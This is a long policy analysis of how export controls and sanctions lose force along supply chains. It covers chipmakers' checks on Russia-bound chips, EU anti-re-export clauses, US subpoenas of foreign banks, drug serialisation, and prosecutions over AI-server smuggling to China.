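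A company can use sales figures to decide where to look for diverted goods, but this works badly for large markets. The Senate staff studied four chipmakers: AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments. Together they shipped over 550 times as many chips to Kazakhstan in 2023 as in 2021, and their shipments to Turkey rose to 2.4 times the earlier level. Sales to China and Hong Kong fell over the same period, although the Senate staff considered them the source of the vast majority of the chips still reaching Russia. A diverted shipment that would stand out in Kazakhstan is hard to notice among the millions of chips that Chinese factories buy.

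### What the chipmakers checked

The four companies told the Senate staff that their direct customers were not the main source of diversion. If so, the chips were mostly diverted further along the chain, and the companies most needed to know how well their distributors vetted customers. Some companies investigated this far more thoroughly than others.

| Company | Audits of distributors' export controls, as of September 2024 | Response to CAR's requests to trace chips found in weapons |
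|---|---|---|
| AMD | Part of every distributor audit, but not every distributor each year | Answered in three to four months, with the distributor and intended user where known |
| Analog Devices | Part of every distributor audit; planned to cover every distributor yearly from fiscal 2025 | Had not engaged with 20 requests by March 2024 |
| Intel | No routine audits; some commercial audits touched on the subject | Answered 31 requests, more than two-thirds of them after six months or longer |
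| Texas Instruments | No routine audits, though its contracts allowed them | Had given CAR no findings on more than 100 requests by July 2024 |

A trace request gives a manufacturer proof of where its product ended up, which it rarely gets. If the manufacturer can match the part to a distributor and a customer, it may find the intermediary responsible and block later sales. Intel answered one question about the distribution chain by pointing to the public list of distributors on its website. Analog Devices said it contacted CAR in July 2024, after learning that the US government trusted the organisation.

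Texas Instruments also sold chips directly through its website, where buyers didn't have to name an end user. They ticked a box to confirm that they were not military users and that the chips were not for military use. When BIS asked about a buyer who appeared to be supplying Russia, the company could provide only the ticked boxes. It told the Senate staff that the site also explains the export rules and requires customers to accept them. But a dishonest buyer can do both, and neither step gives investigators the end user's name.

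In July 2023 someone sent a Texas Instruments investigator a tip alleging that a customer of the company's largest distributor was diverting chips. The tip included the names of the chip families and the intended recipients, along with photographs of boxes supposedly on their way to Russia. Texas Instruments investigated, and both it and the distributor blocked the customer. But Texas Instruments didn't audit the distributor to find out why its checks had missed the customer or whether they had missed others. Whatever weakness had let the customer through remained, and the customer could return under a new company name.

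In early 2024, BIS gave all four companies customs data and asked them to search their own sales records for the firms named there. Each company found buyers that posed a risk of diversion and took steps to stop selling to them. The KSE Institute had used similar data in a report published in June 2023. Several banks contacted the institute to ask how they could use the data, but no chipmaker did. AMD later ran a special report in its commercial screening software and found another 11 suspicious companies. In these cases the chipmakers had the information, or could have bought it, but had not made the effort to use it.

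AMD told the Senate staff that it had not audited its own export compliance department since the invasion because it had identified no specific problems. That reasoning is circular, since an audit is one of the main ways to identify problems. Analog Devices, by contrast, reviewed its whole compliance programme, identified brokers and resale websites as serious risks, and stopped selling through them. Its new team examined sales and stock records for signs of resale and blocked $66 million of sales in fiscal 2023.

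The Senate staff judged the companies against recommended practice, not legal minimums, and didn't estimate how many chips better checks would have kept from Russia. Defense One's *The big loophole allowing Russia to access US chips?* (2024) reported that Senator Blumenthal went further at the hearing, accusing manufacturers of "objectively and consciously failing" to stop Russia from benefiting. The evidence of neglect is strong, particularly for Texas Instruments, but the staff report doesn't show that any of the four companies wanted its chips to reach Russia.

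### What trade statistics show

According to Brookings' *Transshipments from the EU to Russia*, exports to Central Asia and the Caucasus grew more after the invasion than local demand could explain, though the paper describes its evidence as circumstantial. Exports could also have risen for other reasons, such as companies moving to the region from Russia. In *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions*, Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2024) tried to separate these explanations.

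They compared monthly exports from the EU and the UK, product by product, from January 2017 to December 2023, with 2,182 product codes counted as sanctioned goods. The method takes three differences. Suppose, as an invented example, that after the sanctions, exports to Kyrgyzstan rise by 90% for sanctioned goods and 50% for other goods, a gap of 40 percentage points. Exports to the rest of the world rise by 15% for sanctioned goods and 10% for others, a gap of five points. Subtracting the second gap from the first leaves 35 points. These are hard to attribute to a general boom in Kyrgyzstan or to worldwide demand for those products, so sanctions are the most likely cause.

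Exports of sanctioned military-use, industrial and luxury goods to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose about 25% to 45% more than exports of other goods. The two groups had followed similar trends before the war. New routes appeared within two to four months of the sanctions.

Many of the goods never reached the country named on their papers. Chupilkin and colleagues compared European countries' recorded exports to each of the three countries with the imports that country recorded. The two figures roughly matched before 2022. Then the import figures dropped sharply, and more than $2 billion of goods was missing from the import records in each of the next two years. For one category of engine parts, recorded imports fell from 95% of recorded exports in 2021 to 17% in 2022. The obvious explanation is that trucks with papers for Kyrgyzstan unloaded in Russia. About half of the abnormal exports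 to the three countries seem to have disappeared this way.

Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan belong to a customs union with Russia, so a truck bound for one of them can pass through Russia with few checks. The same discrepancy was about a tenth as large for other neutral countries that border the union. Chupilkin and colleagues suggest that customs officers at that border record whether goods have left the union. A routine border stamp may have prevented more diversion than the exporter's declaration, because the officer who applies it has seen the goods.

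Banks may have provided another independent check. Exporters usually sell some products with a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay the exporter once the exporter provides the right documents. The exporter's bank and the importer's bank must then each check their own customer. The extra exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries were much smaller for these products, and in one estimate they were not statistically distinguishable from zero. Products that need letters of credit may differ in other ways that make them harder to divert, so this result only suggests that the banks' checks helped.

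Researchers disagree about how much the rerouting mattered. Brookings calls the flows massive, while the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development describes their scale as limited (Usov, *EBRD analyses trade flows between Russia, Caucasus and Central Asia*). They differ mainly because the flows can be compared with different things. The extra exports from advanced economies equalled 8% to 11% of the economies of Kyrgyzstan and Armenia in 2022, which gave both countries a reason not to check the trade closely. But for sanctioned goods, the extra exports replaced less than 10% of the direct European exports that Russia had lost. Russia made up more of the loss by buying from China and Turkey, which had not joined the sanctions.

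Products varied widely around that average. For more than 450 product codes, the extra exports to the three countries offset over half of the fall in direct sales to Russia, and for laptops they exceeded the entire fall. A low overall figure is therefore not reassuring if the goods that got through include those weapons makers need.

### The "no re-export to Russia" clause

The EU tried to stop such resales by contract. Article 12g of its main Russia sanctions regulation, adopted in December 2023 and in force since 20 March 2024, applies to exports of especially sensitive goods, including aircraft parts, firearms and the electronics Russia most wants for its weapons. The EU seller's contract must forbid the buyer to re-export these goods to Russia or for use there. It must also give the seller adequate remedies if the buyer breaks this term, and a seller that learns of a breach must tell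 its national authorities. Sales to close partners such as the United States and Japan are exempt.

Suppose a German company sells chips to a distributor in Turkey, which sells them to a trader in Kyrgyzstan, who sends them to Russia. If the German company finds out, it can cancel the distributor's contract and perhaps collect a penalty, but it has no contract with the trader. Article 12g doesn't itself require the distributor to ban its customers from reselling to Russia. The European Commission's model clause partly fills this gap. Under it, the buyer promises to monitor resellers and to make its best efforts to keep them from undermining the ban. But the distributor would lose business by keeping that promise strictly, and the German company would often have to rely on the distributor's account of whether it had.

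There is little evidence on whether the clause works. Chupilkin and colleagues' data end three months before it took effect. The Caspian Post's *The Central Asian Corridor Powering Russia's Wartime Trade* cites a report that exports of some high-priority goods from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan to Russia rose in 2025. This suggests the clause didn't stop this trade, but the goods may have come from countries where it doesn't apply, and exports might have risen more without it.

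Researchers could use the exemptions for a fairly good experiment, comparing sales of covered and uncovered goods to exempt and non-exempt countries before and after March 2024. They would struggle to separate the clause's effects from those of other measures, because the United States was pressing banks and traders over many of the same goods at the time.

There is clearer evidence on an earlier EU measure. In February 2023 the EU restricted the transit through Russia of goods with both civilian and military uses. During 2023, the quantity of these goods that went missing on the way to the three neighbours fell relative to other goods, though some still went missing. Customs officers could identify the restricted journeys from the exporter's own papers, without having to find out what a foreign buyer would do later.

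### Does leakage mean failure?

American chips found in Russian missiles are weak evidence that export controls don't work, though some critics treat every one as proof. A missile needs only a few chips, so finding them is little help in estimating how many Russia failed to get or what it paid for the ones it got.

Total imports are a better measure. In the KSE Institute's customs figures, Russia's imports of battlefield goods fell by almost half and then recovered to within about 10% of their earlier level. The controls clearly delayed deliveries. By 2023 the controls' effect on total imports looks small, but these figures are in dollars, and prices had changed.

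Chupilkin and colleagues estimate that the average price of EU exports to Russia rose 11% more than otherwise expected. For exports to Russia from Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, the rise was around 70%. If Russia paid 11% more for battlefield goods overall, then 10% less spending bought about 19% fewer goods. If it paid 70% more, it got 47% fewer. The 11% figure is probably closer, because much of the trade had moved to China, whose prices for sanctioned goods rose by an extra 10% to 15%. Part of any increase may also reflect Russian buyers choosing more expensive models within a category, in which case they got fewer goods but not lower quality.

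The comparison with pre-war imports may also understate the effect of the controls. Russia was fighting a large war and wanted more electronics, so its imports would probably have grown without restrictions. But many Western firms left Russia voluntarily, so some of the decline would have happened without any legal duty to check.

Higher prices matter less to a weapons maker than to most buyers. If a missile costs $1 million and contains $5,000 of foreign chips, doubling the price of the chips adds 0.5% to its cost, which a government at war will pay. Controls on electronics therefore hurt weapons makers mainly by causing shortages, delays and the use of worse substitutes, which trade statistics measure poorly.

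The oil cap needs a different test, since it was meant to reduce what Russia earned while letting its oil through. Research that Chupilkin and colleagues cite found that Russia largely redirected its oil to other markets after the European embargo and the cap, which was not a failure in itself. A price of $110 a barrel under a $44 cap is much stronger evidence against the policy, because it means the cap was not setting the price of Russian oil. Russia may still have earned less than it otherwise would have, if buyers demanded discounts for the legal risk or if it had to spend heavily on its own tankers and insurance. Those losses would come from the difficulty of operating without Western services, whether or not attestations were true.

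## What keeps verification working beyond the first intermediary?

The oil attestations and the ticked boxes on a chipmaker's website both relied on evidence from the person with the most to hide. Governments and companies have tried to avoid this by demanding records from distant intermediaries, attaching evidence to the goods, approving the end user in advance, or holding the first seller liable for what happens later.

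### Reaching through a US bank account

US Bank 1 could only ask Danske's Estonian branch questions, but the US government can demand a foreign bank's records. Section 319(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 lets the Treasury Secretary or the Attorney General subpoena any foreign bank that has a correspondent account in the United States, even if the bank has no branch there and wherever the records are kept.

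A foreign bank that refuses to comply with a subpoena may owe up to $50,000 a day under current law, as published on govinfo. Officials can collect this from the bank's US account, or order the American bank holding it to close the account within ten business days. The foreign bank may not tell its customer about the subpoena. That rule would matter with a bank like Danske's Estonian branch, which coached customers when questions about them came from New York.

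The same statute requires checks on some nested relationships before any problem arises. If a respondent has an offshore licence, or a licence from a country that an international body or the Treasury has singled out over money laundering, the correspondent must take reasonable steps to learn which other banks use the account.

A case that began in December 2017 shows how slowly the subpoena power can work. US investigators wanted the records of a defunct Chinese company that they believed was a front for a North Korean business. The company had made more than $100 million in dollar payments in about three years. The investigators subpoenaed three Chinese banks, none of which they suspected of wrongdoing. Two had American branches and received grand jury subpoenas. The third had only a correspondent account, so investigators used section 319(b). PYMNTS, citing the *Financial Times*, identified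 the third bank as Shanghai Pudong Development Bank.

Investigators could have asked the Chinese government for the records under a mutual assistance agreement. But the United States had made 50 such requests for bank records over a decade, according to Judge Tatel's ruling for a federal appeals court in Washington, *In re Sealed Case* (2019). Thirty-five produced nothing, and US officials considered most of the other 15 responses inadequate or late. The banks argued that Chinese law forbade them to hand over records by any other route, and the US government conceded that complying with the subpoenas would break at least some Chinese laws. The court still upheld contempt fines of $50,000 a day against each bank, though it called the choice to enforce the subpoenas "a hard call".

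The third bank also objected that the subpoena covered payments that had not passed through its US account. Tatel rejected this objection because the company apparently existed only to obtain dollars, so all its records were related to that account. In 2021, Congress extended the subpoena power to any account at the foreign bank, which removed most of the difficulty. It also provided that a conflict with foreign secrecy law is not enough on its own to cancel a subpoena.

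By the time the court ruled, the banks had withheld the records for more than a year and a half. A fine of $50,000 a day is about $18 million a year, which a large bank can afford. Losing access to dollars would hurt far more, but the Justice Department had not tried to cut off any of the three, according to Freshfields' *Banks face difficult decisions on compliance with US subpoenas* (2019). Cutting off a large bank also harms its honest customers and the American companies that trade with them, so the threat is probably more credible against small banks.

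Kamaraju and Wiltse, in *You Got Served*, write that prosecutors also used these subpoenas sparingly and that the office reviewing their requests typically refused them to avoid conflicts with foreign governments. The Justice Department's *Establishment of Joint Task Force October 7* (2025) suspended that review for investigations of Hamas. The old restraint remained in other cases, and a subpoena power that officials seldom use gives banks little reason to check their customers more carefully.

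US officials can take money more easily than they can obtain records. Their main power to take it comes from section 319(a), while section 319(b) allows seizure only to collect penalties. If a suspected criminal has $1 million in a bank abroad, US law treats that money as though it were in the bank's US account. Officials take $1 million from the US account, and the bank recovers its loss by deducting the same sum from the customer's account. Before 2001, the bank could usually get the money back by showing that it was the legal owner and had done nothing wrong. Now, as Judge Moss explains in *United States of America v. Sum of $70,990,605 et al* (2015), normally only the depositor can contest the seizure.

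In August 2012 the government used this power to seize $150 million from a US account belonging to Banque Libano Française. That bank held the same amount in Lebanon from the sale of Lebanese Canadian Bank, which prosecutors accused of laundering drug money through channels Hizballah controlled. The Justice Department made no allegation against Banque Libano Française. Lebanese Canadian Bank agreed to forfeit $102 million of the seized money, according to the Justice Department's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces $102 Million Settlement* (2013). The government did not have to persuade a Lebanese court to get it.

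An innocent bank can end up paying for a forfeiture aimed at its customer. In the case before Moss, the government accused an Afghan contractor of fraudulently obtaining at least $77.9 million for moving American military supplies. Officials kept about $4.3 million from the US account of Afghanistan International Bank, where the contractor and his companies had deposits. The bank says Afghan authorities then ordered it to release those deposits to him, so it could not recover the loss. The Attorney General may drop a forfeiture when two countries' laws conflict like this, but doesn't have to.

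Seizure resembles strict liability in this respect, but it gives a bank only a weak reason to examine its depositors, because the bank can usually pass the loss on to the customer. If the bank paid the customer before the seizure, the law treats the bank as the owner of the amount it paid, and it can claim that money back. An evader who withdraws funds quickly therefore leaves little for officials to take.

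Both powers depend on the foreign bank keeping something valuable in the United States. A server reseller doesn't need to keep anything valuable there, and once it has the goods, officials can threaten only its future purchases.

### Evidence attached to the goods

Medicine packages in the United States now carry evidence of their origin, much as newer payment messages carry customers' names. The 2013 Drug Supply Chain Security Act covers manufacturers, repackagers, wholesalers and pharmacies. Each package has a barcode with a product code, serial number, lot number and expiry date, according to Freyr's *DSCSA Final Compliance Deadline for Small Dispensers*. A company that sells the package must also send the buyer an electronic record of the transaction. According to the FDA, the US drug regulator, wholesalers must verify returned drugs before reselling them, and pharmacies must verify drugs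 they suspect are fake.

A pharmacy can ask the manufacturer about a package's serial number instead of relying on what intermediaries say about its origin. If four companies relay that information and each is 90% reliable, the pharmacy gets a true account about 66% of the time. The manufacturer can check the serial number against its own list of the numbers it printed.

A counterfeiter can defeat the check by copying a number from a genuine package, since the manufacturer will confirm that the number is real. The copy can then be detected only if someone notices the same number in two places. This should happen quickly if the counterfeiter prints one number on 1,000 packages, but it may not happen at all if the counterfeiter copies 1,000 different numbers once each, because each number then appears on only two packages.

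The method also suits medicines better than controlled exports. An honest pharmacy wants a genuine drug, so it benefits from a true answer. In the weather-institute chain, the front company holding the servers would stop reporting where they were. Investigators could use the gap to identify the last company that did report, but not to find out where the servers went. Location checks built into chips are an attempt to solve that problem.

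The drug law has taken far longer to implement than Congress intended. Its most demanding requirements were due in November 2023, but the FDA promised not to enforce them for a year and then granted exemptions. These moved the deadline to May 2025 for manufacturers, August 2025 for wholesalers and November 2025 for larger pharmacies, according to Hogan Lovells' *DSCSA supply chain rules in 2026, and how upstream partners can de-risk*. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA again delays Drug Supply Chain Security Act enforcement* reported that an earlier exemption gave small pharmacies, those with 25 or fewer full-time pharmacists and technicians, until November 2026.

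In August 2026 the FDA extended small pharmacies' exemption by a year, to 27 November 2027. The extension gives the agency time to finish studying how the law affects them, publish the results for comment and hold a public meeting, according to the FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act*. After that date, small pharmacies must exchange records electronically, verify suspect drugs, answer other companies' queries and trace individual packages, according to Morris & Dickson's *FDA Provides a Little Breathing Room for Small Dispensers*. If the date holds, the law will have taken 14 years to reach every pharmacy.

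Cost explains part of the delay. Companies had to invest significantly in technology, change their procedures, train staff and coordinate with trading partners, according to ArentFox Schiff's *A Refill on Relief*. Much of this costs about the same for a small company as for a large one. For example, software and training that cost $20,000 a year would add 20 cents per package at a pharmacy handling 100,000 packages a year, but $2 at one handling 10,000.

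These delays show how hard it is to get a whole industry to share data. They don't show whether the system catches fakes, which would require knowing how many counterfeits reached pharmacies before and after the rules applied. An evader who can choose a route has a reason to prefer pharmacies that don't yet have to check.

### Approving the end user first

Under the validated end-user programme of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which dates from 2007, officials check the end user directly. A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and others reviews a company that wants to receive controlled goods. If the committee approves the company, BIS publishes its name and the facilities and goods covered. *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (BIS, 2025) explains that any supplier can then send those goods to those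 facilities without applying for a licence. A supplier that delivers directly to a listed factory therefore doesn't have to rely on a distributor's word for who the user is.

The programme also replaces many small checks with one thorough one. When BIS removed three facilities in China from the list, it estimated that suppliers would have to submit about 1,000 more licence applications a year, an increase of roughly 2.5% on the number it received in 2023. Its official estimate of the burden is 495 hours, or about half an hour per application. This covers filling in the forms but not the officials' review or any time a factory spends waiting for parts.

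The three facilities made chips for the South Korean companies Samsung and SK hynix. When the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, BIS gave the two companies a waiver to keep supplying their factories there. A year later it replaced the waiver with validated end-user status, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Says VEU Program Is Loophole* (2025). In August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw this status from 31 December. BIS called the programme a "loophole" because it let certain foreign companies send equipment and technology to China without a specific licence, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS to Revoke VEU Status for China Facilities* (2025).

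But the programme is meant to let approved companies do without specific licences. BIS does not accuse the factories of diverting anything in its rule, so their removal is better evidence of a change in policy than of bad vetting. Annual licences have since replaced the open-ended approvals, according to IBS Electronics' *U.S. Replaces Open-Ended China Fab Access with Annual Licenses*. Officials can re-examine the factories at each yearly renewal, but the owners have less certainty.

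The list could also fall out of date. One of the three facilities still appeared on it as Intel's, although SK hynix had bought the factory earlier in 2025. This probably did little harm, because officials had already approved SK hynix for another site. A similar delay would be more serious if no one had vetted the buyer, since suppliers might go on trusting the old entry.

Approval in advance works best for buyers like chip factories, which are few, large and stationary, buy similar equipment every year, and have a lot to lose by reselling it. A committee can't review every small trader who orders $11,000 worth of electronics. A January 2025 BIS rule extends the idea to other large firms by creating lists of approved chip designers and chip-packaging companies. The rule was still in force in mid-2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year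 Update* (2026).

### Making the first seller liable

Legislators can also let sellers decide how to check, and punish them if the goods reach the wrong user. How thoroughly sellers check then depends on what the law accepts as a defence.

In the weather-institute example, the manufacturer faced an expected penalty of $50,000. Suppose it can collect an attestation for $200, which catches nobody because an impostor will sign it. It can also pay an inspector $20,000 to visit the institute, a check that exposes 60% of impostors. The table shows the manufacturer's expected total cost for checks and penalties, again using invented figures.

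| Rule | No check | Attestation only | Attestation and visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, with no credit for paperwork | $50,000 | $50,200 | $40,200 |
| Strict liability, but an attestation cuts the penalty by 90% | $50,000 | $5,200 | $22,200 |
| Knowledge standard, with no red flags | $0 | $200 | $20,200 |

The manufacturer sends an inspector only under the first rule. Under the second, it only collects a signature, roughly as an insurer does under the oil price cap. Under the third, it does nothing unless a regulator requires the paperwork or a red flag appears.

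Even the first rule works only if the manufacturer can buy a good enough check. The visit costs $20,000 and must expose more than 40% of impostors to save more than that. A check from the manufacturer's own office, which caught about 4% of bad users in the earlier example, would save $2,000. If no affordable check is good enough, the manufacturer may treat penalties as a cost of doing business or stop selling to the region, as some banks did when they closed correspondent accounts.

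Regulators can keep strict liability from producing only paperwork by giving companies credit for the quality of their checks rather than for having a document. OFAC took this approach with Adani, classing the case as egregious even though the company's shipping papers looked valid.

Recent US export penalties have mostly been for things companies knew or should have noticed. Miller & Chevalier describes three cases. Cadence Design Systems, which makes software for designing chips, had "reason to know" that a Chinese customer was an alias for a military university on a US restricted list. It kept exporting to a related organisation after its lawyers had identified the warning signs, and paid combined penalties of $140 million. The German manufacturer Bosch knew that Huawei or its affiliates would use its products but didn't recognise that the products needed US licences, and it paid about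 $36 million. Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, paid about $252 million after its staff applied the wrong legal test to machines assembled in South Korea.

None of these penalties depended on a user being hidden behind several resellers. They give companies a strong reason to act on warnings and hire competent export lawyers, but much less reason to investigate a customer's customers.

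### Audit rights and limits on resale

A manufacturer that wants to know more about its distributor's customers can include a right to audit in the contract. Suppose the distributor makes 200 sales a year, ten of them to front companies, and an auditor examines 20 sales at random. The sample has a 66% chance of including at least one bad sale. If the auditor recognises only half of the bad sales, because the others have convincing forged papers, the chance of finding one falls to about 40%. This is still far better than an attestation, and the distributor may check more carefully if it expects an audit.

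An audit of the distributor doesn't cover the reseller unless the distributor's own contracts allow it. The auditor mostly sees what the distributor has on file, which may be only another relayed check. To get independent evidence, the auditor would have to contact some of the end users.

The larger problem is that manufacturers may not use their audit rights. Texas Instruments could audit its distributors' export controls but did not do so routinely. This is unsurprising under a knowledge standard, because a company can be better off not asking. Strict liability would give the company a reason to audit, and the audit right would give it a more useful check than another signature. The two probably work better together than alone, though this is a prediction from the incentive model. A proper test would compare similar companies under different rules.

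Limits on resale reduce the number of intermediaries instead of adding inspections. In the example, if the manufacturer lets the distributor sell only to named end users, the distributor deals directly with the institute, without the reseller or the system builder. If each party has a 90% chance of passing on the truth, true information reaches the manufacturer 81% of the time after two steps, compared with 66% after four.

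The manufacturer can also appoint fewer distributors. In the earlier example, cutting their number from ten to three would reduce an evader's chance of finding a supplier from 65% to 27%.

These limits can reduce sales. Resellers offer small quantities, credit and local service, and a customer who depends on these may turn to a competitor. Analog Devices accepted some lost sales when it stopped selling through brokers and resale websites. A contractual limit also binds only the buyer that signed it, as with the EU's ban on re-export to Russia, and the seller must find out about a resale before it can enforce the limit. If a manufacturer learns the serial number of a diverted server, it can look up which distributor received it.

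### Matching measures to weaknesses

| Measure | Form of weakening it mainly addresses | How it helps | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena to a foreign bank | Lost information | Officials get records directly from the distant bank | Foreign law forbids disclosure, or the records name only a front company |
| Seizure from a US account | Lost accountability | Officials can take money without a foreign court's help | The customer has already withdrawn the money |
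| Serial numbers on packages | Lost information | A buyer can ask the manufacturer directly | Counterfeiters copy genuine numbers, or a company doesn't scan |
| Validated end users | Lost information and lost effort | Officials check the user once for all suppliers | The list falls out of date, or the user later resells |
| Strict liability with no credit for paperwork | Lost effort | The seller gains from a check that works | No affordable check is good enough, so the seller pays or leaves the market |
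| Strict liability with a safe harbour for attestations | Lost accountability, in part | Investigators can prosecute whoever signed a false statement | Companies collect signatures and look no further |
| Audit rights | Lost effort | The distributor expects someone to inspect its files | The manufacturer doesn't use them, or the files contain only relayed checks |
| Limits on resale | Lost information | Fewer parties stand between seller and user | The buyer resells secretly |

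## How do controlled AI chips reach buyers who are barred from them?

The chips that train and run advanced AI models cost far more than the electronics found in Russian missiles. A server with eight of them can sell for several hundred thousand dollars, and a single order can be worth hundreds of millions, so sellers can afford checks that would wipe out the profit on an $11,000 box of components. The United States requires a licence to send the most capable of these chips to China, but many have reached China without one.

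### From the chip designer to the data centre

Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, designs them, and TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, manufactures them. Nvidia sells most of the finished chips to companies that build servers, such as Super Micro Computer in California. The server maker may sell directly to a data centre operator or go through a distributor and a reseller. The operator then uses the servers or rents them out.

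Nvidia knows which factory or warehouse it ships to. The server maker has a delivery address, which may belong to a distributor, and the distributor knows where the reseller takes delivery. Only the data centre's operator and whoever installed the servers can be sure which building they are in. If the operator later moves them, companies earlier in the supply chain may learn of it only through a warranty repair request, which a smuggler has good reason not to make.

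An official looking for diverted chips can't learn much from where the buyer is billed. According to Nvidia's annual report for fiscal 2025, which ended in January 2025, customers billed in Singapore accounted for 18% of revenue, but goods shipped there accounted for less than 2%. On total revenue of about $130 billion, that means Nvidia billed more than $20 billion to Singapore for goods it sent elsewhere. The gap isn't evidence of smuggling. Nvidia says customers use Singapore to centralise their invoicing, which is common among multinational companies.

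### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three people with conspiring to divert servers to China. Two of them worked for the servers' manufacturer. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* summarises the indictment, which refers to the company only as the "U.S. Manufacturer". News reports identify it as Super Micro.

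Prosecutors allege that Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the manufacturer, and Steven Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office, worked with brokers who had customers in China. The two men told executives at a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. Many of the servers went from the United States to the manufacturer's site in Taiwan and then to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. The defendants and Company-1's executives gave the manufacturer false documents naming Company-1 as the end user so that the manufacturer's staff would approve the orders.

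Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers this way in 2024 and 2025, according to the indictment. Prosecutors say at least $510 million of American-assembled servers were diverted to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

In August 2025 the manufacturer sent auditors to see the servers. The real ones were already gone, so the conspirators allegedly filled Company-1's storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas. They later prepared some of these replicas for a Commerce Department inspection. Prosecutors say surveillance cameras filmed outside broker Willy Sun and another man using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes. Prosecutors describe this only as an attempt to pass the inspection.

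| Defendant | Role, according to prosecutors | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw | Co-founder, board member and senior vice president | Pleaded not guilty; trial moved to March 2027 |
| Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang | General manager in Taiwan | Has not appeared in court |
| Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun | Outside broker and "fixer" | Pleaded guilty in October 2026; sentencing in September 2027 |
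| Shuwei "Sam" Shao | Chinese businessman who helped finance purchases | Charged in December 2026 |

Only Sun has admitted guilt so far. He pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026). Prosecutors must still prove their case against Liaw, who has left Super Micro's board, and they have not charged Super Micro. In August the company denied that anyone now in its top management had known of the diversion (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). The court postponed Liaw's trial from November after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026).

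Prosecutors added Shao to the case on 8 December, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) reports that Shao, Liaw and Chang each face three conspiracy counts.

If the allegations are true, a lack of money for checks was not the problem. A $20,000 visit like the one in the earlier example would have cost less than 0.001% of what Company-1 spent. The manufacturer did send auditors, whereas Texas Instruments sent none after receiving a tip about its largest distributor. But unlike in the weather-institute example, where the liar was at the far end of the chain, two of the seller's senior employees allegedly helped the buyer deceive the seller's own compliance team.

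The replicas also show how much an inspection depends on what the inspector does on site. Reading labels proves little, because a fake server can carry a sticker with a genuine serial number. Switching on a few machines would have exposed the replicas. Even if only a tenth of the servers in a warehouse are fake, an inspector who picks 20 at random and powers them up has an 88% chance of finding at least one.

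### Other prosecutions

The other American cases are smaller. One appears in *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* (2026), a notice republished by MCAC, an intelligence-sharing centre in Maryland.

| Buyer or defendants | Route | Value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, California | Singapore and Malaysia | Tens of millions of dollars | Two people charged, August 2025 |
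| Hao Global, Texas | China, Hong Kong and elsewhere, with false shipping papers | At least $160 million | Company and owner pleaded guilty, October 2025 |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | Malaysia and Thailand | About $3.9 million in payments from China | Four people charged, November 2025 |
| Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English | Thailand | Millions of dollars | Three people charged, March 2026 |
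| A California man | — | $300 million | One person charged, autumn 2026 |

The first three companies were all in the United States. A sale from one American company to another needs no export licence, so the seller has less reason to ask where the goods will end up. The buyer becomes the exporter and files the export papers itself. Some of these buyers should still have looked odd. One was called Janford Realtor, though prosecutors say it never took part in a property deal. BIS's list of red flags includes a similar mismatch between buyer and product, a bakery that orders lasers.

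### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company in Singapore, is harder to judge because it had a plausible use for the servers it bought. It spent at least $4.6 billion on Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Renting out chips that stayed in Southeast Asia was mostly legal until the remote-access rule of November 2026, but sending restricted chips to China without a licence was illegal throughout. A seller could therefore know that Megaspeed had Chinese customers without proof that it was breaking the law.

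The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list. The same month, American agents and Singaporean officers did an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The two departments published this timeline in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), but gave no results from the check.

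*Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (Revell, 2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed to its Entity List, a public list of parties that need a licence to receive American goods. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months earlier. During those months, a reseller that checked only the government's lists would have found nothing against Megaspeed. US Bank 1's quiet departure from Danske's Estonian branch had similarly left other banks without a public warning.

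The listing covers six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and BIS will normally refuse any licence to supply them. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred. This lower standard lets officials act before they can prove a crime, but they may also cut off a company that has done nothing wrong.

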